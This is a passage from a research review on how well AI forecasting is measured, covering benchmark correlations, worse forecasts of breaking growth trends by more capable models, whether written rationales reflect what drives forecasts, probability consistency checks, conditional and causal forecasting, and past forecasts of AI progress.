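| ForecastBench tournament | 4 | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.99 |
| ForecastBench preliminary (dataset questions) | 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Metaculus FutureEval | 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Prophet Arena | 3 | 0.51 | −0.65 |

On three of the four leaderboards, the general index predicted forecasting scores better than the specialised benchmark did. Taken at face value, this suggests that forecasting scores mostly reflect general ability rather than a separate forecasting skill.

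The samples are too small to support that conclusion either. On the ForecastBench tournament, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 65.4 and 66.3, and the much weaker Gemma 4 31B scored 61.5. These scores will correlate highly with almost any test on which Gemma does badly. With only four models, the p-value could be no lower than 0.083 even if both tests ranked them identically.

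Across the 11 main models in CivWorldBench, the general index correlated at 0.67 to 0.92 with scores for forecasting quantities such as civilizations' treasuries, depending on how much of the world the models could see. Its correlations with scores for inferring the civilizations' hidden personalities, such as how aggressive they were, were only −0.03 to 0.11. GLM-5.3 was the best model at forecasting quantities when it could see every civilization, but it did slightly worse than chance at inferring personalities.

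This could mean that predicting what a civilization will do and understanding why are separate abilities, or it could mean that the personality scores were too noisy to correlate with anything. Most models were close to chance on the personality task, and scores near chance are largely noise. Even an observer program with privileged information ranked only 59% of pairs of civilizations correctly.

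### When more capable models forecast worse

Most of the forecasting scores so far grade the probability a model gives to a specific event. CivWorldBench's forecasts of quantities instead required a range of values, and the more capable models still tended to do better. But Merrill and colleagues, who also built ForecastBench-Sim, found that more capable models can do worse when they have to describe the whole range of possible outcomes.

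Models gave five numbers for each question: the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. A model's 90th percentile is the value it gives the outcome a 90% chance of staying below. The scoring rule for these forecasts was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which in effect calculates a Brier score for every possible threshold and adds them up. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, and lower is better.

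In the Freeciv games, the correlation between ECI and accuracy under this score fell from +0.67 at turn 90 to −0.42 at turn 270 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02, 28 models). More capable models tended to forecast the near future better but the distant future worse. On the yes-or-no questions about the same games, the correlation with ECI was +0.45.

To check whether the difference came from the questions, the researchers converted the numeric forecasts into yes-or-no ones. They used the models' percentiles to calculate the probability that each outcome would exceed the middle result for that question across the games. On the four quantities most prone to decline, the same forecasts had a correlation with ECI of +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under CRPS.

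More capable models did worse at turn 270 on forecasts of a civilization's treasury, territory, population and number of cities, all of which can collapse. They did slightly better on its number of technologies, which can't fall, and on its overall score. Only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own. Treasuries fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of games. With treasury excluded, the correlation between capability and performance on the other three quantities that can collapse was −0.26, which could easily be chance.

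### Why the scoring rule matters so much

Each percentile has its own penalty, known as pinball loss. For a 90th-percentile forecast q and an outcome y, the penalty is

0.1 × (q − y) if the outcome is below the forecast, or 0.9 × (y − q) if it is above

If the outcome is 100, a 90th-percentile forecast of 300 receives a penalty of 0.1 × 200 = 20, and a forecast of 3,000 receives a penalty of 0.1 × 2,900 = 290. Both forecasters correctly put the outcome below their 90th percentile, but the second receives a much larger penalty because that forecast was further above the outcome.

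The high forecast can be reasonable. If growth had continued and the outcome had been 3,000, the penalty would have been 0.9 × 2,700 = 2,430 for the forecast of 300 and zero for the forecast of 3,000. If those are the only two possible outcomes, the higher forecast has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of continued growth exceeds 10%. A forecaster therefore has to recognise the trend and judge how likely it is to break.

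According to Merrill and colleagues, more capable models detect growth better and commit to it more strongly. They raise their upper estimates a lot but barely raise their lower ones. In the games, the correlation between ECI and accuracy at the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at turn 90 to −0.57 at turn 270, while the correlation at the 10th percentile stayed fairly flat.

An ordinary Brier score barely penalizes this kind of mistake. Suppose a model's 90th percentile for a disease is a million cases and the outcome is 1,000. On a question about whether cases will exceed 500,000, the model might give a probability of 15%, for a penalty of only 0.0225. But its forecast implies at least a 10% chance of exceeding each threshold between 1,000 and a million. CRPS adds at least 0.01 for each of those 999,000 thresholds, for a total of at least 9,990.

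One of the paper's checks complicates the explanation. Outcomes should fall below a model's 90th percentile 90% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time at turn 270 of the games and 21% of the time in 16-week forecasts of real measles epidemics. Upper estimates were usually too low. The more capable models came closer to 90% and were right to raise their estimates, but some raised them much too far on some questions.

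The averages may therefore depend on a minority of extreme forecasts. On the measles data, the average error of OpenAI's o4-mini was over 100,000 cases, compared with about 400 for the Mistral Large models. Merrill and colleagues attribute the penalty to the many ordinary cases in which growth stops early. But measles outcomes exceeded the 90th percentile almost four times out of five, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The evidence better supports the claim that more capable models sometimes make enormous errors than the claim that they usually forecast worse.

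### Synthetic epidemics and Llama

A strategy game is too complex to show what causes the reversal, so the researchers simulated 50 epidemics. They used the standard SIR model, in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. New infections on a day equal β × S × I/N, where S is the number of susceptible people, I the number infected, N the population and β the transmission rate. A fixed share of infected people recover each day. Between days 70 and 149, a public-health intervention cuts transmission by 30% to 70%.

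Models were given the first 60 days as an unlabeled list of numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. With typical settings from the paper's range (β of 0.3 and 15% recovering each day), early infections grow by 15% a day. At that rate, they would be more than five trillion times higher after 210 days. The simulated populations never exceeded a million people, so a model that extends the early curve will forecast far more infections than there are people.

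The correlation between ECI and accuracy was −0.62 (95% interval −0.83 to −0.26, 27 models). As a control, the models forecast series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop. The correlation on these series was +0.61 (0.30 to 0.82, 30 models), and it was also positive when the drop was permanent. One appendix contradicts the main text by describing the linear control as showing no correlation, but more capable models did not do worse on it in either account.

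The control shows that a sudden drop alone is not enough to cause the reversal. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the reversal requires both accelerating growth and a break in the trend. They didn't test accelerating growth that continues, so their evidence that the break is necessary is incomplete. The claim is plausible, since a model that extends a curve aggressively should do well if the curve keeps going.

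Models with different ECI scores also differ in developer, age and training data. To separate the effect of size from that of later training, the researchers compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 at each of two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. One version was the base model, trained only to continue text, and the other had been trained further to act as an assistant. The table gives the median error over 100 series at 210 steps ahead.

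| Model | Epidemics | Straight-line growth, no drop |
|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70B assistant | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405B base | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405B assistant | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Greater model size and assistant training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them much worse. Assistant training multiplied the error by at least ten on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. The errors are medians, so a few very inaccurate forecasts can't explain the larger model's decline. At 16 steps ahead, the four models were about equally accurate.

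The experiment has three limitations. The linear series differed from the epidemics both in the shape of their growth and in having no drop. The models had to continue a bare list of numbers, which is an unnatural format for an assistant. The assistant training also combined several methods, so the result doesn't identify which of them worsened performance.

### Measles and other real data

Real epidemics and financial bubbles often grow faster and faster before the trend breaks. The researchers tested models on COVID-19 cases in 60 countries, house prices in 19 US cities and 12 episodes of hyperinflation. When the numbers had no labels, more capable models did worse on all three, with correlations of −0.54, −0.67 and −0.59. But the researchers chose these cases because the trend had broken, so any forecast that extended the trend was bound to score poorly.

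The measles data avoid this selection because they include every usable season in US states and territories from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine (1,339 series). Models saw 12 weeks of case counts from the start of a season and forecast the next 20 weeks or so. The correlation with ECI was +0.64 at two weeks, about zero at eight, −0.42 at 16 and −0.41 at 20.

The intervals for the last two figures only just exclude zero, and leaving out one developer can change the correlation considerably. Without the three Mistral models, which were among the most accurate despite modest ECI scores, the 16-week correlation was only −0.20. But choosing one model at random from each release family gave a negative correlation in all 10,000 draws, so the negative correlation isn't due to including several versions of the same model.

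On the same measles forecasts, greater model capability again correlated with better Brier scores, at all nine thresholds tested, from low to high case counts. The penalty for the bad forecasts must therefore come mainly from case counts far above the highest threshold.

Influenza showed no reversal. The correlation was +0.14 in recent US data and +0.22 in older epidemics, though only seven models were tested on the older epidemics. Merrill and colleagues suggest that flu epidemics don't grow explosively enough to produce one.

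### How far the reversal extends

The models in this study had ECI scores from 114 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 155 (Claude Opus 4.6), below today's best. Some earlier examples of inverse scaling disappeared as models improved further. Merrill and colleagues saw no sign of this happening in the range they tested, but they couldn't test beyond it.

Most of the models also forecast with limited reasoning. The epidemic, measles and economic tests set reasoning to its lowest level where they could, whereas ECI uses each model's best score, often achieved with a large reasoning budget. When three strong models repeated part of the measles test with more reasoning, they improved at some intermediate horizons but hardly changed at the longest ones. In the games, the correlation was −0.56 among the 11 models that used reasoning (p = 0.07), so limited reasoning probably didn't cause the reversal.

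Naming the subject made more difference. When the prompt identified the country and start date of a COVID-19 series, the correlation with ECI went from −0.49 to +0.39. More capable models apparently had information about how such epidemics went and used it. Because these were past events, some models may have memorized the actual case counts, which would make the improvement less impressive. Naming the city and the price index also removed the reversal for house prices. For measles, adding one sentence to identify the series as data on a communicable disease moved the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08.

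These results limit how far the study applies to ordinary forecasting questions, which always name their subject. They also make extending the curve less clearly a failure of reasoning. A person who saw only 60 rising numbers might do the same, although a careful one would consider that almost nothing grows by 15% a day for seven months.

The bots slightly outscored the professionals on Metaculus's numeric questions, which suggests that bots are not generally weak at forecasting whole distributions. ForecastBench has no such questions, so the correlation of 0.68 between its scores and ECI can't show whether the best models would give sensible upper estimates for an epidemic.

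Missing context is least convincing as an explanation for the errors on hyperinflation, because naming the country made no difference. When asked what had been happening in each economy, four models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. While forecasting prices in Brazil from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stop the inflation, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

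## Whether accurate forecasts come from sound reasoning

A single forecast gets the same Brier score whether the reasons behind it are good or bad. Bad reasons should lower accuracy over hundreds of questions, so a strong record is some evidence of a good method, but it doesn't show what the method is. Language models usually write an argument before giving a probability, and reading that argument seems like an easy way to find out.

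The argument a model gives for its forecast can be unsound, meaning that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. It can also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe what produced the forecast, so a model could write an excellent argument that had no effect on its forecast.

### Comparing explanations with what happened

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) grades models' sources and explanations as well as their answers. Its 345 settled questions come from news reports and Polymarket. Software gives the model a forecast date, usually halfway through the period the question was open, and hides everything published later. The model submits an answer, a probability and its sources. In some settings it also draws a causal graph, a set of dated events with arrows showing which ones cause or prevent others.

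For comparison, another AI system collected articles after each outcome about how it came about and built a reference graph. Source precision is the share of a model's sources that the reference also used. Key-event recall is the share of the reference's five most influential events that appear in the model's graph. The table gives averages for six models on 120 of the questions. It leaves out questions that opened before a model's training data ended. GPT-5.4's accuracy from memory alone was 69% without this filter and 53% with it.

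| Setting | Accuracy | Source precision | Key-event recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own knowledge | 58.7% | – | – |
| Own knowledge and a causal graph | 56.6% | – | 4.9% |
| Search up to the forecast date | 68.8% | 62.9% | – |
| Search and a causal graph | 64.4% | 58.5% | 9.8% |
| The same, one day before the question is settled | 74.7% | 68.4% | 14.4% |
| Live web, no date limit | 88.8% | – | 10.5% |

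Search raised accuracy by ten points, but all six models were less accurate when they also drew a graph than with search alone. With the live web, models were far more accurate than they were halfway through the question's life, but they recalled hardly any more key events. The questions were already settled, so a model could often find the outcome without working out what had led to it.

If good reasoning produced the correct answers, correct forecasts should have better sources and cover more key events than wrong ones. With search and a graph, source precision was 62.6% for correct forecasts and 48.0% for wrong ones, while key-event recall was 10.8% and 8.0%. That difference in recall is one extra event in about seven questions. The gaps were smaller in other settings. With search alone, source precision was 63.7% for correct forecasts and 61.5% for wrong ones.

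These comparisons could overstate or understate the link between reasoning and accuracy. A reference built in hindsight favours forecasts that turned out right. If a model sensibly gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the reference will contain the reasons it didn't, and the model's sources will look irrelevant. Errors in the reference can also hide a real link. Human reviewers accepted only 68% of the 492 reference events they checked. The rule for matching events also missed paraphrases, and a looser rule raised recall with search and a graph from 9.8% to 14.2%. Some key events may have happened after the forecast date, so a model could miss them however well it reasoned.

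### Removing one article at a time

An explanation can fit events well without having produced the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues tested for this in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast from news articles, which gives an answer and its confidence in it. They removed one article at a time, making 1,303 removals across 354 questions, and compared the average of three responses with and without the article.

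If an article influenced the forecast, the written reasoning should change when the article is removed. The researchers measured this change by comparing the wording of responses with and without the article, then subtracting the normal variation between responses to the same prompt. The change in reasoning had a Spearman correlation of only 0.215 with the change in confidence. Removing the article moved the model's confidence by more than five percentage points in 460 cases, but in 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally would between runs.

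The 23% may be too high. Overlap in wording is a crude way to compare arguments, since changing "likely" to "unlikely" reverses a conclusion but barely alters the text. Confidence can also change by chance. If its standard deviation between runs were six points, two three-run averages would differ by more than five points about 30% of the time, even if the article were irrelevant. But the test also misses some influence, because a model that switched to a different answer with the same confidence would count as unaffected.

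The reasoning was more revealing when the researchers inserted a misleading article, written by another AI model, into the prompts for 489 questions. The forecast moved and the reasoning cited the article on 81% of the questions, while the forecast moved without any mention of the article on only 2.5%. The reasoning was mostly faithful, but it was unsound because the model treated any plausible article as strong evidence, a mistake that someone reading the reasoning could have spotted.

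### Inside the model

Sarfati and colleagues trained a classifier, or probe, on the model's internal activity. On 302 questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model was about 93% confident, it was right 70% of the time.

However, the probe was no better than the model's stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, both rated the right answer higher about 76% of the time. The probe had mainly corrected the model's overconfidence. Results for another model, GLM-4.5-Air, are better evidence that internal activity contains information missing from stated confidence. Its probe rated the right answer higher 78% of the time, compared with 69% for its stated confidence. The probe still did better when the researchers excluded responses whose reasoning had already revealed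 the probability. For a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's advantage was not statistically significant after a similar check.

When the researchers removed or added articles, changes in the probe's estimate correlated at 0.565 with changes in stated confidence. They contrast this with 0.215 for written reasoning, but the higher figure includes the misleading articles, whose effects were probably larger and easier to detect. In the 107 cases where confidence changed and the written reasoning did not, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as confidence 78.5% of the time. This suggests that the model's internal activity reflected influences that its written reasoning left out, although a probe reading the same responses would also pick up some chance variation.

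The reasoning may change so little because the model has often chosen an answer before writing any. Sarfati and colleagues had a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the model answer immediately, with its reasoning section left empty. On 67% of test questions, its immediate answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points and corrected just 4% of wrong immediate answers.

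The model could still have reasoned by weighing the articles while processing the prompt, before it produced a word. Much of the task may also have been recognising a likely name, since the 8-billion-parameter model was right at least 86% of the time when an article mentioned the correct answer and at most 33% when none did. Written reasoning probably matters more for agents that have to decide what to search for next, and Metaculus's bots scored higher when they reasoned for longer.

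### Pricing a contradiction

Researchers can also test a model's reasoning without reading its arguments, by asking related questions whose answers constrain one another. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and a candidate can't be more likely to win by five points than to win at all. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) built ten such checks and measured violations by the risk-free profit a bettor could make from them.

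"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" gives the example of a model that assigns both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning a presidential election. If each forecast is treated as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if that party wins, a bettor can sell the model one ticket on each party for a total of $1.20. At most one of them can win, so the bettor pays out no more than $1 and keeps at least 20 cents, or the whole $1.20 if a third party wins. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a profit a Dutch book.

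The contradiction also makes the forecasts less accurate, and anyone can tell this before the election, because changing both to 50% would improve their average Brier score whatever the result. If either main party wins, the score would improve from (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26 to 0.25. If neither wins, it would improve from 0.36 to 0.25.

Paleka and colleagues counted a contradiction as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, gave probabilities for an event and its opposite that failed this test on 58% of questions from forecasting platforms.

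### Whether consistent models are more accurate

In tests of eight models with various prompts, the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Inconsistency over all ten checks correlated with the Brier score at between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The error rate on MMLU, a broad exam, correlated with the Brier score at 0.38 and 0.55 on the two sets of questions. Consistency predicted accuracy better than exam results did on both sets, which gives some support to the view that accurate forecasts come from sound reasoning. But the sample was small, and the correlations for individual checks ranged from 0.92 for conditional probabilities to −0.36 for opposites.

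A forecaster can be consistent without being accurate. For example, one that answers 50% to every question will always give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to remove contradictions, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

More recent models still give contradictory forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 of them, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, on the next day's share returns. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about each of the 14 combinations of ranges in a separate conversation. They measured inconsistency as the guaranteed profit per dollar staked. The two 60% forecasts would score 0.10, which is also how far each would have to move to remove the contradiction.

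Average scores ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight model from August 2025, older and generally less capable than several of the others. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the rankings by consistency and accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.91. The task may partly explain the close match. Daily returns are very hard to predict, so good forecasts mostly follow past frequencies, and a model that follows them will be both consistent and fairly accurate. The link could be weaker on questions about elections or wars.

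GPT-OSS-120B's answers contradicted each other more when the prompt included irrelevant remarks, even a remark that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning. The most disruptive remarks, such as a gut feeling that the probability was 70%, increased the inconsistency about tenfold. The inconsistency almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions together. This shows that the model often failed to apply the laws of probability when given a single question, even though it could apply them when given the related questions too.

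Contradictions also appear on ordinary forecasting questions. On ForecastBench, Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%, even with web search. Averaging ten runs reduced the squared error by 76%, so much of this inconsistency was random. Chandak and colleagues found that training on outcomes also reduced contradictions about whether two events would both happen, by 42% on one measure and 75% on another. Developers can therefore improve a system's consistency by averaging, just as they can improve its calibration, without improving how it reasons about any one question.

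### What a written argument is worth

The best evidence that models' written reasoning is useful comes from a model that Yuan and colleagues trained to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts. Its revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but most of that improvement disappeared when the researchers withheld the reasoning behind the forecasts. The improvement did not come from removing contradictions. It was 9.7% without training for consistency, and 8.9% when the model received ten runs of the same question instead of related questions. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 itself to reconcile the forecasts, it made them perfectly consistent but 4% less accurate.

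The reasoning in that test included facts from web searches and lists of points for and against. The facts may have helped more than the argument, but text written only to justify a number would probably not have helped as much. This is compatible with Sarfati and colleagues' results, because an argument can contain useful information and still leave out something that influenced the forecast.

People's explanations are incomplete too. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 55,463 forecasts with written rationales from the Good Judgment Project. The median rationale was 35 words, which leaves little room for everything a forecaster considered. GPT-4o scored each rationale for 60 features, such as statistical reasoning and oversimplification, and the researchers combined these scores into a measure of quality designed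 to predict accuracy. This measure correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. It identified weak forecasters better than it distinguished good ones from the best. Past accuracy predicted a forecaster's later accuracy better than the rationales did, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.55.

Human readers were worse than the AI-based measure at judging single forecasts. Their ratings of 5,190 rationales had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the AI-based measure on the same rationales. This comparison somewhat favours the AI-based measure, because GPT-4o saw the probabilities and the readers did not. Readers also rated longer rationales higher, though length was almost unrelated to accuracy.

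Forecasters are scored on outcomes so that nobody has to decide whose argument sounds best. These findings support answering doubts about models' reasoning by pointing out that it would be inconsistent to dismiss a model's record because its explanations are incomplete while accepting a superforecaster's record. None of these studies tested whether a superforecaster's rationale changed when articles were removed from their reading.

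A model that forecasts well on hundreds of new questions has some ability, even if its written reasons don't describe how it produces its forecasts. But if they don't, a persuasive argument next to an accurate forecast is poor evidence that the ability is sound reasoning. How the forecasts respond to changes in the prompt is better evidence. Strong evidence should move them a lot, weak evidence a little, and irrelevant remarks not at all. Eternis-Forecaster did badly when given false evidence, and GPT-OSS-120B did badly when given irrelevant remarks. Neither is among today's best forecasters, and none of these studies tested the systems that lead ForecastBench.

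## Whether forecasting skill carries over to questions that cannot be graded

Much of the interest in forecasting scores comes from the hope that AI systems that forecast well will also judge well on questions that cannot be graded. A government that chooses between two policies, or a laboratory that chooses between two lines of research, will often never learn whether it chose well, because nobody can observe where the alternative would have led. An AI system that has shown good judgment on thousands of questions that events did settle may deserve more trust on these. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, call forecasting "a robust and ungameable measure of general intelligence", and high scores on such a measure would justify a good deal of trust.

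The Forecasting Research Institute already relies on a version of this reasoning. It says AI's parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench gives "some basis" for thinking AI forecasting may now be the best available. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced AIRO, a dashboard on which four leading language models estimate the risk of catastrophes as far ahead as 2100. In September, their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. A panel of human experts had given 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 on a similar question.

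That basis is weaker than it sounds because the entries that drew level in July came from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind, while AIRO uses OpenAI and Anthropic models, which the institute picked for their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The four models' forecasts also differ, ranging from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra) for 2050. It will take decades to find out which was closer.

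### The steps of the argument

Trusting a good forecaster on ungradable questions takes four assumptions:

- The system forecasts well on questions that events settle.
- It does so through abilities that the ungradable questions also need.
- Those abilities work about as well when the questions differ in subject, form and time span.
- Good advice takes little beyond accurate forecasts, or someone else supplies the rest.

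Only the best AI systems meet the first condition. In Metaculus's summer tournament, the professionals were barely ahead of the team of the ten best bots, but Wilson reports that they beat a team of all 274 bots by 12.08 points per question. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for advice can't assume it forecasts as well as a specialised system, although Alexander estimates that ordinary models are only about six months behind.

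The evidence on the second is mixed, since search, averaging and calibration all contribute to accuracy. The other two are easier to examine by asking questions that are less and less like ordinary ones and seeing where accuracy drops.

### Conditional forecasts

A conditional question is about what will follow if something else happens, such as whether crime will rise if a city cuts its police budget. Advisers need conditional forecasts more than unconditional ones because decision-makers want to compare the results of each option.

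There is little evidence on how well models answer conditional questions. The main evidence is a test that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in about late 2025. Alexander reports, without giving figures, that models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully grasp what a conditional question was. The experts who described the test to him expected gradual improvement and thought models were still worse at this than top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months.

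Companies aren't waiting for it. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a commercial service that forecasts both branches together, with the condition true and with it false, so that the two answers stay coherent. Coherence here has an exact meaning. If a policy has a 40% chance of adoption, and a recession has a 30% chance with the policy and 20% without it, the overall chance of a recession must be

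0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 20% = 24%

A system that gives 35% overall has contradicted itself. As with other consistency checks, passing this one doesn't make the forecasts accurate.

Conditional forecasts are slow to score because they can be scored only if their conditions come true. If each condition has a 20% chance, researchers need about 500 questions to get 100 scored forecasts. Those 100 also won't be typical of the 500. Governments tend to adopt policies where circumstances favour them, so a model could be very bad at predicting the effects of unlikely policies and still have a good score.

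### "If it happens" and "if we make it happen"

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. Alexander gives the example of forecasting whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. Voters may elect Democrats because the economy is weak, and it may stay weak no matter who governs.

Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or healthy before the election. Democrats win 80% of the time if it is weak and 40% if it is healthy. A weak economy leads to a bad following year 60% of the time and a healthy one 20% of the time, whichever party wins. Among the cases where Democrats win, the following year is bad in

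(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 47%

The same calculation for a Republican win gives 30%. Both forecasts are exactly right, but they don't show that electing Democrats does economic harm, because in this example the winner has no effect on the economy.

Statisticians write the conditional probability as P(Y | X) and the causal one as P(Y | do(X)), where "do" means that someone brings X about instead of just seeing it occur. If Z stands for the earlier state of the economy, and it is the only thing that affects both the vote and the later economy, then

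P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) × P(Z)

with the sum taken over the possible values of Z. For either party this gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%.

The experts Alexander spoke to suggested that AI could make causal forecasts by combining many conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no background variables produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but manageable for a program. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method succeeds only if the variables include the common causes of the decision and the outcome, and leave out consequences of the decision. Choosing them requires part of the causal understanding that the method is meant to supply.

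### Interventions in a simulated world

ForecastBench-Sim, the strategy-game benchmark, can score causal forecasts because a saved game can be altered and replayed. At the moment of the forecast, Lee and colleagues either switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. Models forecast later events in the game once without knowing about the change and once knowing about it, and the researchers compared both forecasts with what happened in the altered game.

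Knowing about the change brought the average forecast closer to the truth for all nine models. The gains ran from 0.029 to 0.057 for the change of government and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the 500 gold added to a treasury. This test is easy to pass because the comparison forecast was made without taking the change into account. Raising the estimate of the treasury after someone adds gold to it is usually enough to produce a gain.

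A control experiment on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, is harder to interpret. The model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.169 for ordinary forecasts, 0.165 when the prompt contained an empty condition, and 0.360 when the prompt described the real change to a republic. Lee and colleagues infer that the model was responding to the content of the change, not just to the word "if". That inference is fair, but 0.360 is far worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by always answering 50%, so the result is not evidence of good causal reasoning.

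It is unclear from the paper whether the 0.169 refers to the altered game or the original. If it refers to the altered game, learning about the change more than doubled the model's error. If it refers to the original, the altered game may just have been much harder to forecast, and the information could still have helped. Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations, which seems right.

The tests also don't yet show whether models can distinguish observing a change from causing it. Civilizations that become republics on their own have usually developed further than others, since they must first discover that form of government. A civilization that an experimenter turns into a republic doesn't gain this lead. A model that understands the difference should forecast the two cases differently, but the benchmark's published questions don't yet include civilizations that became republics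 on their own.

### Forecasts of AI progress

People with excellent forecasting records can still do badly on questions that can be graded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the AI questions from its 2022 tournament. The table gives the probabilities participants assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
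|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU (broad exam) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Top score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too much from green technology, so superforecasters do not always expect too little change. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all the tournament's settled questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

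AI researchers were no better at forecasting AI's progress in mathematics. According to Todd, more than 1,000 of them answered a survey in December 2024, and their median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the prize problems. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

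Todd traces the errors in other forecasts to two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often placed estimates halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated every percentage point on a benchmark as equal progress, though going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and later forecasts were more accurate. So a forecaster can learn a new field, but Todd's good record in other fields didn't prevent these mistakes.

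There is less evidence that AI forecasters make the same error. Alexander says that they too have underestimated progress every year, but gives only one example, the 5% chance of a solved Millennium Problem mentioned earlier. A better test will be whether the best ECI score on 10 March 2027 is close to 176, the median forecast from AIRO's models, which anyone will be able to check. Merrill and colleagues also found that more capable models made worse forecasts of growth that speeds up and may suddenly break.

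Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that the median forecast in one survey was 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, against an actual 40.7%. The median forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low. Some forecasters overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and they later revised the figure to about 75%.

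The direction of the error also depends on what people try to predict. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google with the length implied by one extrapolation from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated length was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Forecasters who learned to expect rapid gains on benchmarks could therefore greatly overestimate gains in messy everyday work.

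Forecasting skill also appears to carry over poorly from technology to politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions by Daniel Kokotajlo. Most of the technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, but most of those about politics and culture did not. Nardo attributes this to the method of extending steady trends, which works well for computing power and badly for governments. This is one person's record, but the explanation would also apply to a model that had learned to extend trends.

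### Short-term accuracy and long-term views

The 2022 tournament was partly designed to test whether skill at short-term forecasting could guide people on long-term questions. Participants forecast events a few years away and gave their views on the risk of human catastrophe by 2100. If the most accurate forecasters on the short-term questions had also been the least worried about catastrophe, for example, outsiders would have had some reason to worry less.

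The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about the long-term risks were all close to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that forecasters' accuracy to date provides limited evidence about whose long-term views to believe.

This doesn't show that good short-term forecasters are bad at long-term questions, since nobody knows the long-term answers. They could each be better at those questions and still disagree about the direction. Accuracy on only 38 questions is also a noisy measure, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Another set of questions, due in 2030, will make it possible to compare accuracy over about three years directly with accuracy over eight.

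### Predicting research results

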